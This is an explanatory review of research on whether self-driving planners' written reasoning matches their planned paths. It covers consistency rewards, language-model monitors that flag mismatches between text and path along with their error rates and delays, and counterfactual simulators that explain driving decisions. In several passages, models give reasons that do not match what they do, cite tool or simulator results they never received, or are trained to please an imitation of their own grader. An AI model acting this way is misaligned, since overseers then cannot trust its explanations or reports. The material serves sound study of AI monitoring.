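The last pair leaves out the meta-action and compares the justification directly with the path, which can catch errors the other pairs miss. For example, if the justification requires the car to stop, a path that only slows a little may count as "yield", and "yield" fits the justification, even though the car doesn't stop.

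Each pair receives a value *R*, which is 1 if the two items agree and 0 if they don't. The score for the whole trace is the product:

*F* = *R₁* × *R₂* × *R₃* × *R₄* × *R₅*

One contradiction therefore brings the score to 0, however good the rest of the trace is.

The paper's main text and its printed grading instructions differ on the second pair. Under the instructions, the grader compares the justification with the camera image and ignores the scene description, so a justification that cites a cyclist would pass even if the description had left the cyclist out.

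### Why a perfect score is not enough

Foutter and colleagues start from an ideal planner in which each step depends only on the one before it:

```
image -> scene description -> justification -> meta-action -> trajectory
```

If a tester changed this planner's meta-action from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the path would have to turn right, because the image can influence the path only through the meta-action. Foutter and colleagues prove that such a planner always scores 1 if the judge of each pair makes no mistakes. A perfect score is therefore necessary for this strict kind of faithfulness, though they point out that it isn't sufficient.

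Here is a trace for the truck scene that passes every check:

- Scene description: "A delivery truck has stopped in the lane, with a cyclist behind it."
- Justification: "The cyclist may cross, so the car should slow down and wait."
- Meta-action: yield, lane keeping
- Trajectory: 8, 14 and 18 metres along the lane after 1, 2 and 3 seconds

The score would still be 1 if the network had calculated these waypoints from the car's speed and the size of the truck in the image, and would have produced the same ones with any other text. Nguyen and colleagues measured a case of this kind in ORION. Its text matched its plans more closely than Alpamayo-1.5's did, yet shuffling the words did not change their effect.

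*SIFT* (2026) explains that, for language models in general, nobody can directly observe whether reasoning text is faithful. Researchers have to approximate faithfulness, for example by planting a decisive cue that the model doesn't mention, or by having experts audit the reasoning.

Even a failed check does not necessarily mean that the explanation is unfaithful. The proof assumes that every step of a faithful planner makes sense given the step before. But a model might hallucinate a cyclist, write "cyclist ahead" and brake because of what it wrote. Its explanation would fail the comparison with the image even though it reflected the process that produced the braking. The comparison is still useful for measuring whether the text is accurate.

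No practical planner could match the ideal chain. The words "yield, lane keeping" don't describe the curve of the road, so the planner has to use the images again to place its waypoints. The planner in these experiments does this, so the images can affect the path without going through the text.

### Better paths without better reasons

Before training their own planner, Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before and after reinforcement learning. For each of 200 recorded scenes, one annotator judged whether the two checkpoints' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The group separately recorded which checkpoint's path was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

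Reinforcement learning improved the paths' sideways accuracy most reliably when it also improved the explanation. But the paths often improved when the old and new explanations were equally wrong about the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the old explanation. The older checkpoint had better paths only where the explanation had changed and both versions misdescribed the scene.

Foutter and colleagues call the link between the two kinds of improvement inconclusive, which seems right. Reinforcement learning changes the whole network, so it could improve the paths for reasons unrelated to the text, even in a model that relies heavily on its text. Foutter and colleagues didn't edit the explanations, so their comparison can't show whether either checkpoint used them.

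### Training a planner to avoid contradictions

Efforts to train models to reason faithfully began with the examples they imitate. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes several faults in earlier driving datasets, including explanations that only described the surroundings and others that cited events after the decision. NVIDIA's replacement, the Chain of Causation dataset, ties each explanation to an explicit driving decision and includes only the factors that motivate it. A model trained on these better explanations can still learn to write good reasons without learning to base its driving on them.

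Foutter and colleagues added a reward for agreement between the steps. They first collected 40,000 traces, a quarter from each of four sources:

- explanations of human driving that Gemini, Google's language model, had written
- the planner's own output after imitation training
- traces in which they had swapped one part with another scene's
- traces into which Gemini had inserted a subtle contradiction

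Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled each pair in every trace as consistent or inconsistent. To check the labels, four people judged 100 traces. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with their majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The annotators found it hard to judge whether a description fitted the image. One annotator's agreement with the other three on that pair was only about 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

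Pinocchio is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that learned to predict Gemini's labels. On 250 held-out traces, its accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across the five pairs, with consistent and inconsistent cases counting equally. For each pair it outputs a probability *P* that the two items agree, and the planner's reward is

reward = −ADE + ln *P₁* + ln *P₂* + ln *P₃* + ln *P₄* + ln *P₅* + format

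where the format term is 1 for well-formed output and −10 otherwise. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If all five probabilities are 0.95, the logarithms add up to about −0.26. If one of them drops to 0.05, the total falls to −3.2. Because the terms have equal weight, that one contradiction costs the planner as much as an extra 2.9 metres of average path error.

The group trained the planner with GRPO on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it open-loop on about 20,000 from Germany. They trained four other planners from the same starting point with different rewards. The last three columns give the percentage of traces that passed.

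| What the training rewarded | ADE (m) | All five pairs | Image and description | Justification and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (imitation only) | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 43.2 |
| An accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Reasoning close to a reference explanation | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| Text that makes the planner's own path more probable | 5.55 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 38.0 |
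| A path that is less probable after a change of text | 4.20 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| An accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 71.1 |

The paper reports faithfulness gains of 4% and 18%, which are percentage points. Its method scored 61.4, compared with 57.5 for the reference-explanation reward and 43.4 for the path-accuracy reward. Path accuracy worsened by about 16 centimetres. On scenes from the United States, the faithfulness gains were slightly smaller, at 2.4 and 17.4 points.

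Pinocchio's advantage over the reference-explanation reward comes from the two pairs that involve the path. Its planner described the scene correctly less often than the planner trained with that reward. Its failures also often occurred in the same traces. About 31% of the Pinocchio planner's traces failed the comparison between image and description, and 29% failed the one between justification and path, but only 39% failed any comparison, so at least 21% failed both.

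The planner trained with changes of text deserves more attention than its score suggests. Its reward was

tanh(10 × (*p* with its own text − average *p* with five other texts))

where *p* is the probability of its planned waypoints, and the other texts argue for a different manoeuvre. This is close to the intervention that Manalu and colleagues used as a test. It might have made the path depend more on the text, but the score for agreement between pairs would not necessarily rise if it had. Foutter and colleagues did not edit the text of any finished planner, so nobody knows which of the six relies on its reasoning most.

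Another reason for caution is that Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the finished planners. Training against Pinocchio therefore teaches a planner to satisfy an imitation of the model that grades it. This probably doesn't explain all of the 18-point gain, but it could explain the 4-point gain, since the reference-explanation reward came from another model that wasn't trained on Gemini's labels. Human grading of the finished planners would help settle this.

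### Sixty-six altered scenes

The group also tested whether training for consistency helps in rare situations. They used Gemini to edit one hazard, such as a fire on the road, a car driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist, into the front camera image of each of 66 German scenes, then compared each planner's output before and after the edit. The paper reports percentages, converted here to numbers of scenes (apparently out of 65 for Alpamayo-1.5).

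| Planner | Text responds to the hazard | Path responds to the hazard | Text and path fit each other and the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Trained on reference explanations | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Trained on path accuracy | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5 is the difference between five scenes and three, which could easily be chance. The Pinocchio planner's path responded to the edits about twice as often as Alpamayo-1.5's, which is firmer evidence of a difference. But the edits changed only the front camera image, so a model that also uses other cameras or earlier images may have received conflicting input.

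One edited scene showed a person in high-visibility clothing beside a stopped delivery truck. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about nudging left around the truck and planned an erratic path. The path-accuracy planner mentioned the person but kept its speed. Only the Pinocchio planner both mentioned the person and slowed down.

The counts are a sign that the images can affect the path without the text describing why. The Pinocchio planner's path responded properly in 21 scenes, but its text did so in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the planned path avoided a hazard that the text had missed or described badly. Avoiding the hazard is good driving, but a planner that bypasses its explanation would also behave this way.

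### Choosing the action that fits the words

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and filters its actions. *Do What You Say* (2025) applies this to robot manipulation. A model writes a plan and then proposes several action sequences. A simulation predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model selects the sequence whose outcome best fits the plan. On tasks that combine known behaviours in new ways, this improved performance by up to 15% over earlier work.

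The selection step lets the text influence what the robot does, even if the text did not influence the proposed actions. In a car, the same method would make errors in the text more dangerous. If the model wrongly wrote "the left lane is clear" in the truck scene, the filter would favour a path that pulled out.

### Which explanations a monitor can use

Yu and colleagues instead treat the stated manoeuvre as a specification, and their monitors raise an alarm if the planned path doesn't carry it out. This requires the text to describe a sensible manoeuvre, but not to be faithful, because a mismatch shows that one of the two outputs is wrong or incomplete whether or not the text influenced the path.

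To find out how often it does, the group collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5 and named the collection DriveAlignBench. The model drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. An explanation counts as reliable only if it meets three criteria:

- *Grounding*: the camera images support every fact it uses to justify the manoeuvre.
- *Safety*: the proposed manoeuvre would be safe in the actual scene.
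- *Coherence*: the facts plausibly justify the manoeuvre.

One hundred explanations met all three criteria. The other 50 included 43 that misdescribed the scene, 7 that proposed something unsafe and 6 that were incoherent. Six explanations failed two criteria and are counted twice. One explanation recommended keeping distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane. Another recommended nudging left to overtake, towards an oncoming car.

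Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre. Explanations were reliable in 40 of 52 cases for following another vehicle and 61 of 75 for lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 for lane changes, 3 of 10 for overtaking and 3 of 8 for yielding. The explanation would therefore be least reliable in the truck scene, where the car has to choose between overtaking and yielding.

Yu and colleagues picked the scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone. A second annotator independently labelled 10 and agreed with the first on the reliability of 9.

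### Three monitors and a road that bends

The annotators found that 26 of the 100 reliable explanations contradicted the path or described actions missing from it. The group then tested how well three automatic monitors could find these 26.

The *rule-based monitor* is ordinary code. It turns the text into a list of actions using a dictionary of about 200 phrases, and turns the path into another list using thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature. It raises an alarm unless every action in the text also appears in the path, in the right order.

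The *ego-frame monitor* gives a judge, usually a language model, the text and the waypoints, which are measured from the car's own position and heading. The judge scores how well the text and waypoints agree from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

The *lane-aware monitor* gives the judge the same information plus the path's distance from the centre of the lane. It finds the lane by comparing the path with each connected route on a detailed map and choosing the one with the smallest value of

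*e₀*² + *e₁*² + … + *e₆₄*²

where *eₖ* is the sideways distance between waypoint *k* and the centre of that route.

In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning was to nudge left because a rubbish bin stuck out into its lane. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line from the car's nose, so the ego-frame monitor raised an alarm. But the road bent to the right. The extra measurement, taken relative to the lane, showed that the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, a nudge of 1.5 metres in the stated direction. Manalu and colleagues measured Alpamayo's sideways moves from the straight line, so their low agreement figures are hard to trust.

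To compare the monitors, Yu and colleagues use the F1 score. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of real mismatches that raise an alarm, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct, and missed 5 of the 26 mismatches. Its precision is 0.84 (21/25), its recall is 0.81 (21/26), and its F1 is 0.82, compared with 0.38 for the rule-based monitor. The table shows the results for all four judges. Jev is a model that outputs a probability for each possible answer without writing any text.

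| Judge | F1, ego-frame | F1, lane-aware | Mistaken alarms, ego-frame | Mistaken alarms, lane-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 28 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 16 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 15 | 4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 28 | 22 |

Lane data improved every judge, mainly by removing false alarms. The small Qwen model with lane data did better than Opus without it. The lane-aware version also uses adapted instructions and examples, so the lane data may not account for the whole gain.

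Choosing the best-fitting lane may be a weakness at junctions. If the text says "turn left" and the path goes straight on, the monitor will probably measure the path against the straight lane and find it well centred. The distance from the lane centre won't reveal the mistake, but the judge also receives the change in heading, which should.

The remaining errors come partly from judges interpreting words too literally. Qwen rejected "stop" because the car was still moving at 0.02 to 0.06 metres per second. The judges also aren't given the positions of other vehicles. Qwen treated mild acceleration as contradicting text about keeping a distance from the car ahead, although the annotators accepted the path.

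### Contradictions as a warning of danger

The annotators also judged whether each path would create a hazard, ignoring the text. For the 100 reliable explanations, the results were:

| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path contradicts or omits the stated manoeuvre | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Path carries out the stated manoeuvre | 2 | 72 | 74 |

Seven of the 26 inconsistent paths (27%) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones (3%). Inconsistent paths were therefore about ten times as likely to be unsafe in this sample, but with only nine unsafe paths, the true ratio could be quite different.

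The same table shows the limits of any consistency monitor. Even a perfect one would raise 26 alarms, 19 of them for safe paths, and miss two of the nine unsafe ones. The lane-aware monitor came close, flagging 7 unsafe paths with every judge and, with Opus, 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple monitor that raises an alarm when another road user is at most two seconds away flagged 4 unsafe paths and 33 safe ones. Yu and colleagues describe such baselines as reference points, and stronger safety monitors exist.

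A path can match a sensible text and still be dangerous, because the text leaves much of the path unspecified. For example, "Slow down for the truck" would fit a path that slows too late. To study more cases, the group searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 15 unsafe paths with reliable text. Five of the 15 paths followed the text. The lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, depending on the judge, and had no clear advantage over the ego-frame monitor on these scenes.

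Unreliable explanations are a larger gap. The full set of 150 pairs contained 17 unsafe paths, 8 of which came with text that the annotators had rejected. The monitors were tested only after people had removed those cases. A car would need an automatic way to recognise unreliable text before the monitors could be used, and the paper doesn't provide one.

Delay is also a problem. The simulated model produces a new plan every tenth of a second. The table gives the median time the lane-aware monitor took to check one plan, and how far a car at 30 km/h would travel in that time. Yu and colleagues didn't time Opus.

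| Judge | Time (s) | Distance (m) | Alarms on the 91 safe paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 | 254 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 | 31 | 21 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 38 |

In the truck scene, with 25 metres to go, only Jev would finish in time, and it raises the most false alarms. With Qwen, requiring two alarms in a row raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60. At that level, the monitor would be more useful for picking out plans for later review than for braking the car. The group tested it only on saved pairs, so it is unknown whether acting on its alarms would prevent crashes.

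### Keyword checks on Alpamayo-R1

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, used simpler measures on 300 runs of Alpamayo-R1, three for each of 100 recorded scenes. They searched the text for keywords and compared the results with labelled objects and the planned path. Their measure of whether the text names the right objects is

entity fidelity = objects both named and present / objects either named or relevant

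If the labels mark a truck, a cyclist, a pedestrian and an oncoming car as relevant, and the text names only the truck and the cyclist, the score is 2/4. The average score was 35.3%. The planned path matched the stated action in 49.6% of cases. Mayumu and colleagues report the average of these two figures, 42.5%, as overall fidelity.

These figures probably make the text look worse than it is. Alpamayo writes one sentence about one decision, so it can't name everything nearby. The rule treats any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side as relevant, even one on the pavement behind the car, so the 94 cases of "missed pedestrians" may include many people who had no bearing on the decision. A statement about stopping counts as fulfilled only if the path ends below 0.5 metres per second, so a car still braking for a distant red light would fail.

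Mayumu and colleagues' most useful idea is the "silent failure", in which a change to the input alters the path but not the explanation. They blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it. In 38 of 265 runs (14.3%), the path changed and the explanation did not. A monitor that checked only for changes in the explanation would miss all 38. Both changed in another 221 runs, which they label "faithful", but the blurred images could have disrupted the explanation and the path separately.

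### From a tool result to the sentence that cites it

None of these groups tested a pipeline with tools. The extension described here is an inference from their methods, not a published result.

A tool adds one more item to the chain, and therefore more pairs to compare. For the truck scene, with a collision checker that has examined the path "pass on the left", they could be:

| Pair | Agreement | Contradiction |
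|---|---|---|
| Recording and tool result | The cyclist's path does cross the proposed one | The checker used an outdated position for the cyclist |
| Tool result and the sentence citing it | "The checker found a conflict with the cyclist at 4 seconds" | "The checker found the left side clear" |
| Sentence and meta-action | "Decelerate" | "Change lane left" |
| Tool result and trajectory | The path stays behind the truck | The path passes on the left |

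The comparison between a tool result and a sentence could be more dependable than Pinocchio's comparisons, because the tool's output is often a number with a known meaning. After a language model or a parser has extracted the number from the sentence, ordinary code can check that

|number in the sentence − number in the tool result| ≤ tolerance

and that both refer to the same object, quantity and unit. This would have caught AgentThink's mistake of reading a pedestrian's sideways coordinate as the distance ahead.

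The check needs a separate log of the tool's exact output, because a result the model invented in its own text would still match the sentence that cites it. The check should also treat an empty detector result as inconclusive, as Chen and colleagues' system does.

The checker also has to search the log of tool results for important ones that the text leaves out, much as Mayumu and colleagues count objects that the text doesn't mention. Otherwise, if one tool reports a clear lane and another reports a conflict, a model could cite the clear lane accurately, ignore the conflict and still pass the check.

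Traces with more pairs are also more likely to fail. If each pair passes 95% of the time and failures are independent, a trace with five pairs passes 77% of the time and one with eight passes 66%. An inspector would learn more from a record of which pair failed than from the product. Even if every pair passes, finding out whether the plan used the tool result requires intervening on that result.

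## AXIS: explaining a driving decision by rerunning it in a simulator

An intervention can also change the scene and let the car plan again. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses such interventions to answer questions such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" In its system, AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation), a language model requests changes to a simulated scene, reads what the vehicles do after each change and writes an explanation.

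In AXIS, a conventional planner called IGP2 controls the car by searching through possible manoeuvres, and a language model explains the planner's decisions afterwards. The explanation can't have influenced the car's path, but it can still identify the cause of a decision because it draws on simulator experiments as well as the record of the drive. AXIS is a research prototype and has only explained the decisions of simulated cars.

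### How the model questions the simulator

AXIS first converts the observed drive into text. The model then has up to ten rounds, and in each it sends one of four queries, or "DONE" if it needs no more information.

| Query | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `remove` | Deletes a vehicle from the start of the simulation | `remove(1)` |
| `whatif` | Forces a vehicle to carry out a manoeuvre from a given time | `whatif(1, [turn], 40)` |
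| `add` | Places a new vehicle with a starting point and a goal | `add([2, 68], [-3, 14])` |
| `what` | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time | `what(1, 40)` |

The first three are interventions, while `what` only reads the record. Manoeuvres come from a short list that includes changing lanes and stopping, because language models are bad at handling long sequences of steering and acceleration values.

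After an intervention, the simulator plays the scene forward on a two-dimensional map. It returns each vehicle's positions, speeds and manoeuvres, which software turns into text. The paper's 2025 preprint gives examples such as "GiveWay[73-120]", meaning that a vehicle gave way from time step 73 to 120. The model also receives the car's rewards, the scores that its planner tries to maximise. In one example, they are 0.911 for the time to the goal, −0.157 for steering and −0.03 for jolts. The model writes a provisional explanation after each round and a final one at the end, based on the whole exchange.

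### A lane change, tested two ways

In the paper's worked example, vehicle 0 is driving towards a junction in the right lane. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. Vehicle 2 is waiting at the junction. A user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes.

| Query | Result | The model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `what(1, 40)` | Vehicle 1 was changing to the right lane | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
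| `remove(1)` | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| `what(2, 60)` | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 1 had blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down.

In the simulator, vehicle 0 does not change lanes when vehicle 1 is removed. This run doesn't separate the effect of the merging from that of the braking. A run that keeps vehicle 1 in the left lane would help, and DeepSeek-V3, one of the models tested, cites such a run in its answer.

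Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane supports a different claim, that staying would have been worse. IGP2 compares the simulated rewards of different manoeuvres before it picks one, so the lower reward for staying is probably part of why it didn't stay. If the planner were a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, the same run would show that staying was worse, but not that the planner had compared the options.

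No experiment supports the last conclusion. A vehicle that is giving way can still influence others, and only `remove(2)` would have tested whether this one did.

`remove` also takes only one vehicle at a time. If the car would slow for either the stopped truck or the cyclist, it will still slow after just one of them is removed. Audita solves this problem by changing several messages together.

### Scores from a language-model judge

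Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. In five, all the vehicles behave rationally, in two another vehicle behaves irrationally, and in three a vehicle is hidden from view. The preprint lists 22 questions about these scenarios. Five language models were each tested as the explainer, including one that is named o1 in the paper's text but o4-mini in its results. As a baseline, each model also answered from the description of the drive without using the simulator.

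Claude 3.5, rather than people, evaluated the explanations. It scored their correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing them with an expert's description of the scenario. To measure their usefulness, it read each explanation and then predicted the car's goal and next action, choosing from four options each time. The table shows the reported accuracies converted to correct answers out of 22.

| Model | Correctness, baseline | Correctness, AXIS | Goals, baseline | Goals, AXIS | Next actions, baseline | Next actions, AXIS |
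|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 11 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 11 |

Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction improved for four. Next-action prediction improved for two and got worse for three. With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions, or about 12 of 22 each. With Llama's baseline explanations, it predicted only 6 next actions correctly, so a bad explanation can make predictions less accurate than having no explanation.

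The gains in correctness are probably overstated. For each question, the AXIS figures come from the round whose explanation the judge scored highest on correctness and preference (how complete and satisfying it seemed). The best of several attempts will tend to beat a single attempt even if the simulator adds nothing, and a user wouldn't know which round was best.

The preprint also gives averages over all rounds, in which AXIS scored higher than the baseline on correctness in 27 of the 50 combinations of model and scenario, and lower in 23. It scored higher in 18 of the 25 combinations with sensible drivers, but in only 9 of the 25 with irrational or hidden vehicles. These averages include early rounds, when the model had seen few results, so they may understate the quality of the final explanation.

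The judge's standards are also doubtful. In one scenario the car changes lanes to the right, but the expert description gives the direction as left, so the judge may have marked down correct answers. It also gave lower preference scores to explanations without exact times and distances, although AXIS prompts the models to leave out raw data.

Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge AXIS's weakness with irrational drivers. The language models treated every driver as rule-abiding and never requested a simulation in which a vehicle breaks the rules, which an investigator would often need after a crash.

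### Rerunning the planner that was in the car

A rerun explains the decisions of the planner running in the simulator. In the AXIS experiments, the same planner, IGP2, produced both the original drive and the reruns. After a real crash, an investigator would need to run the car's own software in the simulator. A substitute planner might also change lanes because of vehicle 1, but that wouldn't show why the car's planner did.

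Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, rerun the planner itself. They took more than 80,000 scenes from the CARLA simulator, removed each object in turn and had the planner, a neural network called PlanT 2.0, plan again. They score the relevance of an object as

*R* = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, ADE between the two paths / 1.5 m)

and count it as relevant if *R* is above 1. Suppose that removing the cyclist raises the planned speed by 4 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 metres. *R* is then the larger of 2 and 0.2, so the cyclist is relevant.

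The two divisors are noise floors. PlanT's plan can change when the same objects appear in a different order in its input, and 99% of those changes were below 2.0 m/s and 1.5 metres. Like the paraphrase control in the tests on Alpamayo, the noise floors keep such changes from counting as effects, but they also make the method miss real effects smaller than the noise.

Reruns take time, so researchers often use attention weights instead, the numbers that determine how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that they are a poor substitute. The weights identified the relevant object in 98.3% of cases on straight single-lane roads with one such object, but only 48.6% of the relevant objects on straight multi-lane roads with two. Even at a strict setting, when the weights identified a single object on a straight single-lane road, removing it affected the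 plan in only 27.9% of cases.

This method changes one moment and reads the new plan, so it doesn't need to simulate what happens next. AXIS does need to simulate it, so its answers also depend on how the simulated road users behave.

### Other road users in the rerun

If every simulated cyclist brakes for cars, a run in which the car pulls out around the truck will end without a collision. AXIS would then generate an explanation that waiting was unnecessary, which might be badly wrong because the real cyclist might not have braked.

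Simulators that learn from video can also omit the cyclist entirely. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested two world models, which are networks that generate video of how a drive continues after a given action. In a typical case, a car emerges from a side street in the original drive, and the model must predict what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. The usual method gives the model the new action and the footage from before the car appeared. Nothing in that input shows that a car is coming, so the model often generates an empty street.

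CARLA can rerun the same world with a different action, so a generated video can be compared with the correct outcome. Zhang and colleagues did this for 186 cases, scoring videos from two models on a scale where 0 matches a run without the event and 1 matches the true rerun. The models scored 0.38 and 0.31. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 when the researchers also projected the later footage into the new camera position.

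An investigator should therefore give the simulator what happened after the decision as well as before it. Even the improved method covers only one second, during which the other road users follow a fixed script, so it can show that the cyclist would still have been there but not whether the cyclist would have stopped.

### Comparing the explanation with the runs

The final explanation may misreport the results of good experiments. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that vehicle 0 changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. It cited two runs, one that prevented vehicle 1's manoeuvre and one that removed vehicle 1. Both support vehicle 1 as a cause, but neither rules out vehicle 2 as another. In another case, Llama tested removing an unrelated vehicle in round seven and based its explanation on that run alone.

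The correctness score may not reveal such errors, because the judge receives the scenario and the expert description but not the simulation results. A model could invent a run, reach the right conclusion and score 5. Comparing the text with a separate log would reveal the invented run, just as it would reveal invented tool results.

An earlier system, CEMA, avoids this problem by using a fixed program to write its sentences. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose this approach in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* partly because neural text generators hallucinate. CEMA runs 100 simulations per question, varying what the other vehicles do, and ranks possible causes by how strongly they correlate with the decision. In one test, it found the main causes with 20 vehicles on the road. Its sentences are plainer, such as "It will decrease the time to goal",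 but 200 participants rated them at least as highly as explanations written by other people. Unlike AXIS, CEMA needs a model of how likely each behaviour is.

AXIS can make at most ten queries and runs each simulation once. By comparison, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports tests in which each search for a change that would have prevented a failure used 100 to 400 runs.

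### When the planner's answer varies

A single run is enough if the planner always makes the same decision in the same scene, but planners that are language models often don't. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) proposes counterfactual explanations for such planners.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that even at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats and Llama 3.1-8B in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new output. Different words can still lead to the same manoeuvre, so these figures don't measure how often a car would drive differently.

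*Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) reports on simulated traffic with 22 vehicles driven by language models. Across three random seeds, between 51% and 54% of decisions were to adjust speed. These stable averages don't show that individual decisions are repeatable either, since a given vehicle might have decided differently at the same moment in each run.

The remedy is to repeat both the original scene and the changed one, and compare how often the car changes lanes:

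effect = share of lane changes in the original scene − share with vehicle 1 removed

With *n* runs of each version and shares *p₁* and *p₂*, the standard error of the effect is

√((*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) / *n*)

The table applies this to two invented planners.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, original scene | 90% | 70% |
| Lane changes, vehicle 1 removed | 10% | 60% |
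| Effect | 80 points | 10 points |
| Standard error, 10 runs of each | 13 points | 21 points |
| Standard error, 100 runs of each | 4 points | 7 points |

Ten runs of each version are plenty for planner A, but even 100 of each leave it uncertain whether vehicle 1 had any effect on planner B. Yet if AXIS removed vehicle 1 and ran the simulation only once, there would be a 40% chance that planner B stayed in its lane and AXIS named vehicle 1 as the cause. Running 200 single decisions would take about 22 minutes at the 6.74 seconds DriveAgent-R1 took per response, which is acceptable for an investigation.

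*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes this kind of repetition for language-model agents in general. As in *Project Ariadne*, its test changes one step and has the agent regenerate the later ones. It then repeats this several times and reports the fraction of runs that succeed. In a driving pipeline, the tools' outputs can also vary between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment that prevents this by using tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining differences come from the language model.

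Repeated runs support claims about how the planner behaves in a given scene, such as "Vehicle 1 raised the chance of a lane change from 10% to 90%." This result makes vehicle 1 a very likely cause of the one lane change that happened, but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't show whether the planner used its own written reasoning. Testing that requires editing the reasoning text.

The simulations also have to use the same planner that drove the car. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates as one reason commercial language models give different outputs for identical inputs, and recommends fixing the model version where the provider allows it. If the provider has replaced the model since the drive and the log doesn't identify the old version, an investigator may run 200 simulations with the wrong planner.

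## What a driving log must contain: a crash reconstruction, agent logs and recording rules

Rerunning a decision requires a record of its inputs. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much saved data can establish. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash mainly from the car's own records.

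The car had a modular pipeline of the classical kind and no language model.

### From first detection to impact

The table gives the main entries, with speeds converted from miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | None |
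| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
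| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | | | Human operator takes the wheel |

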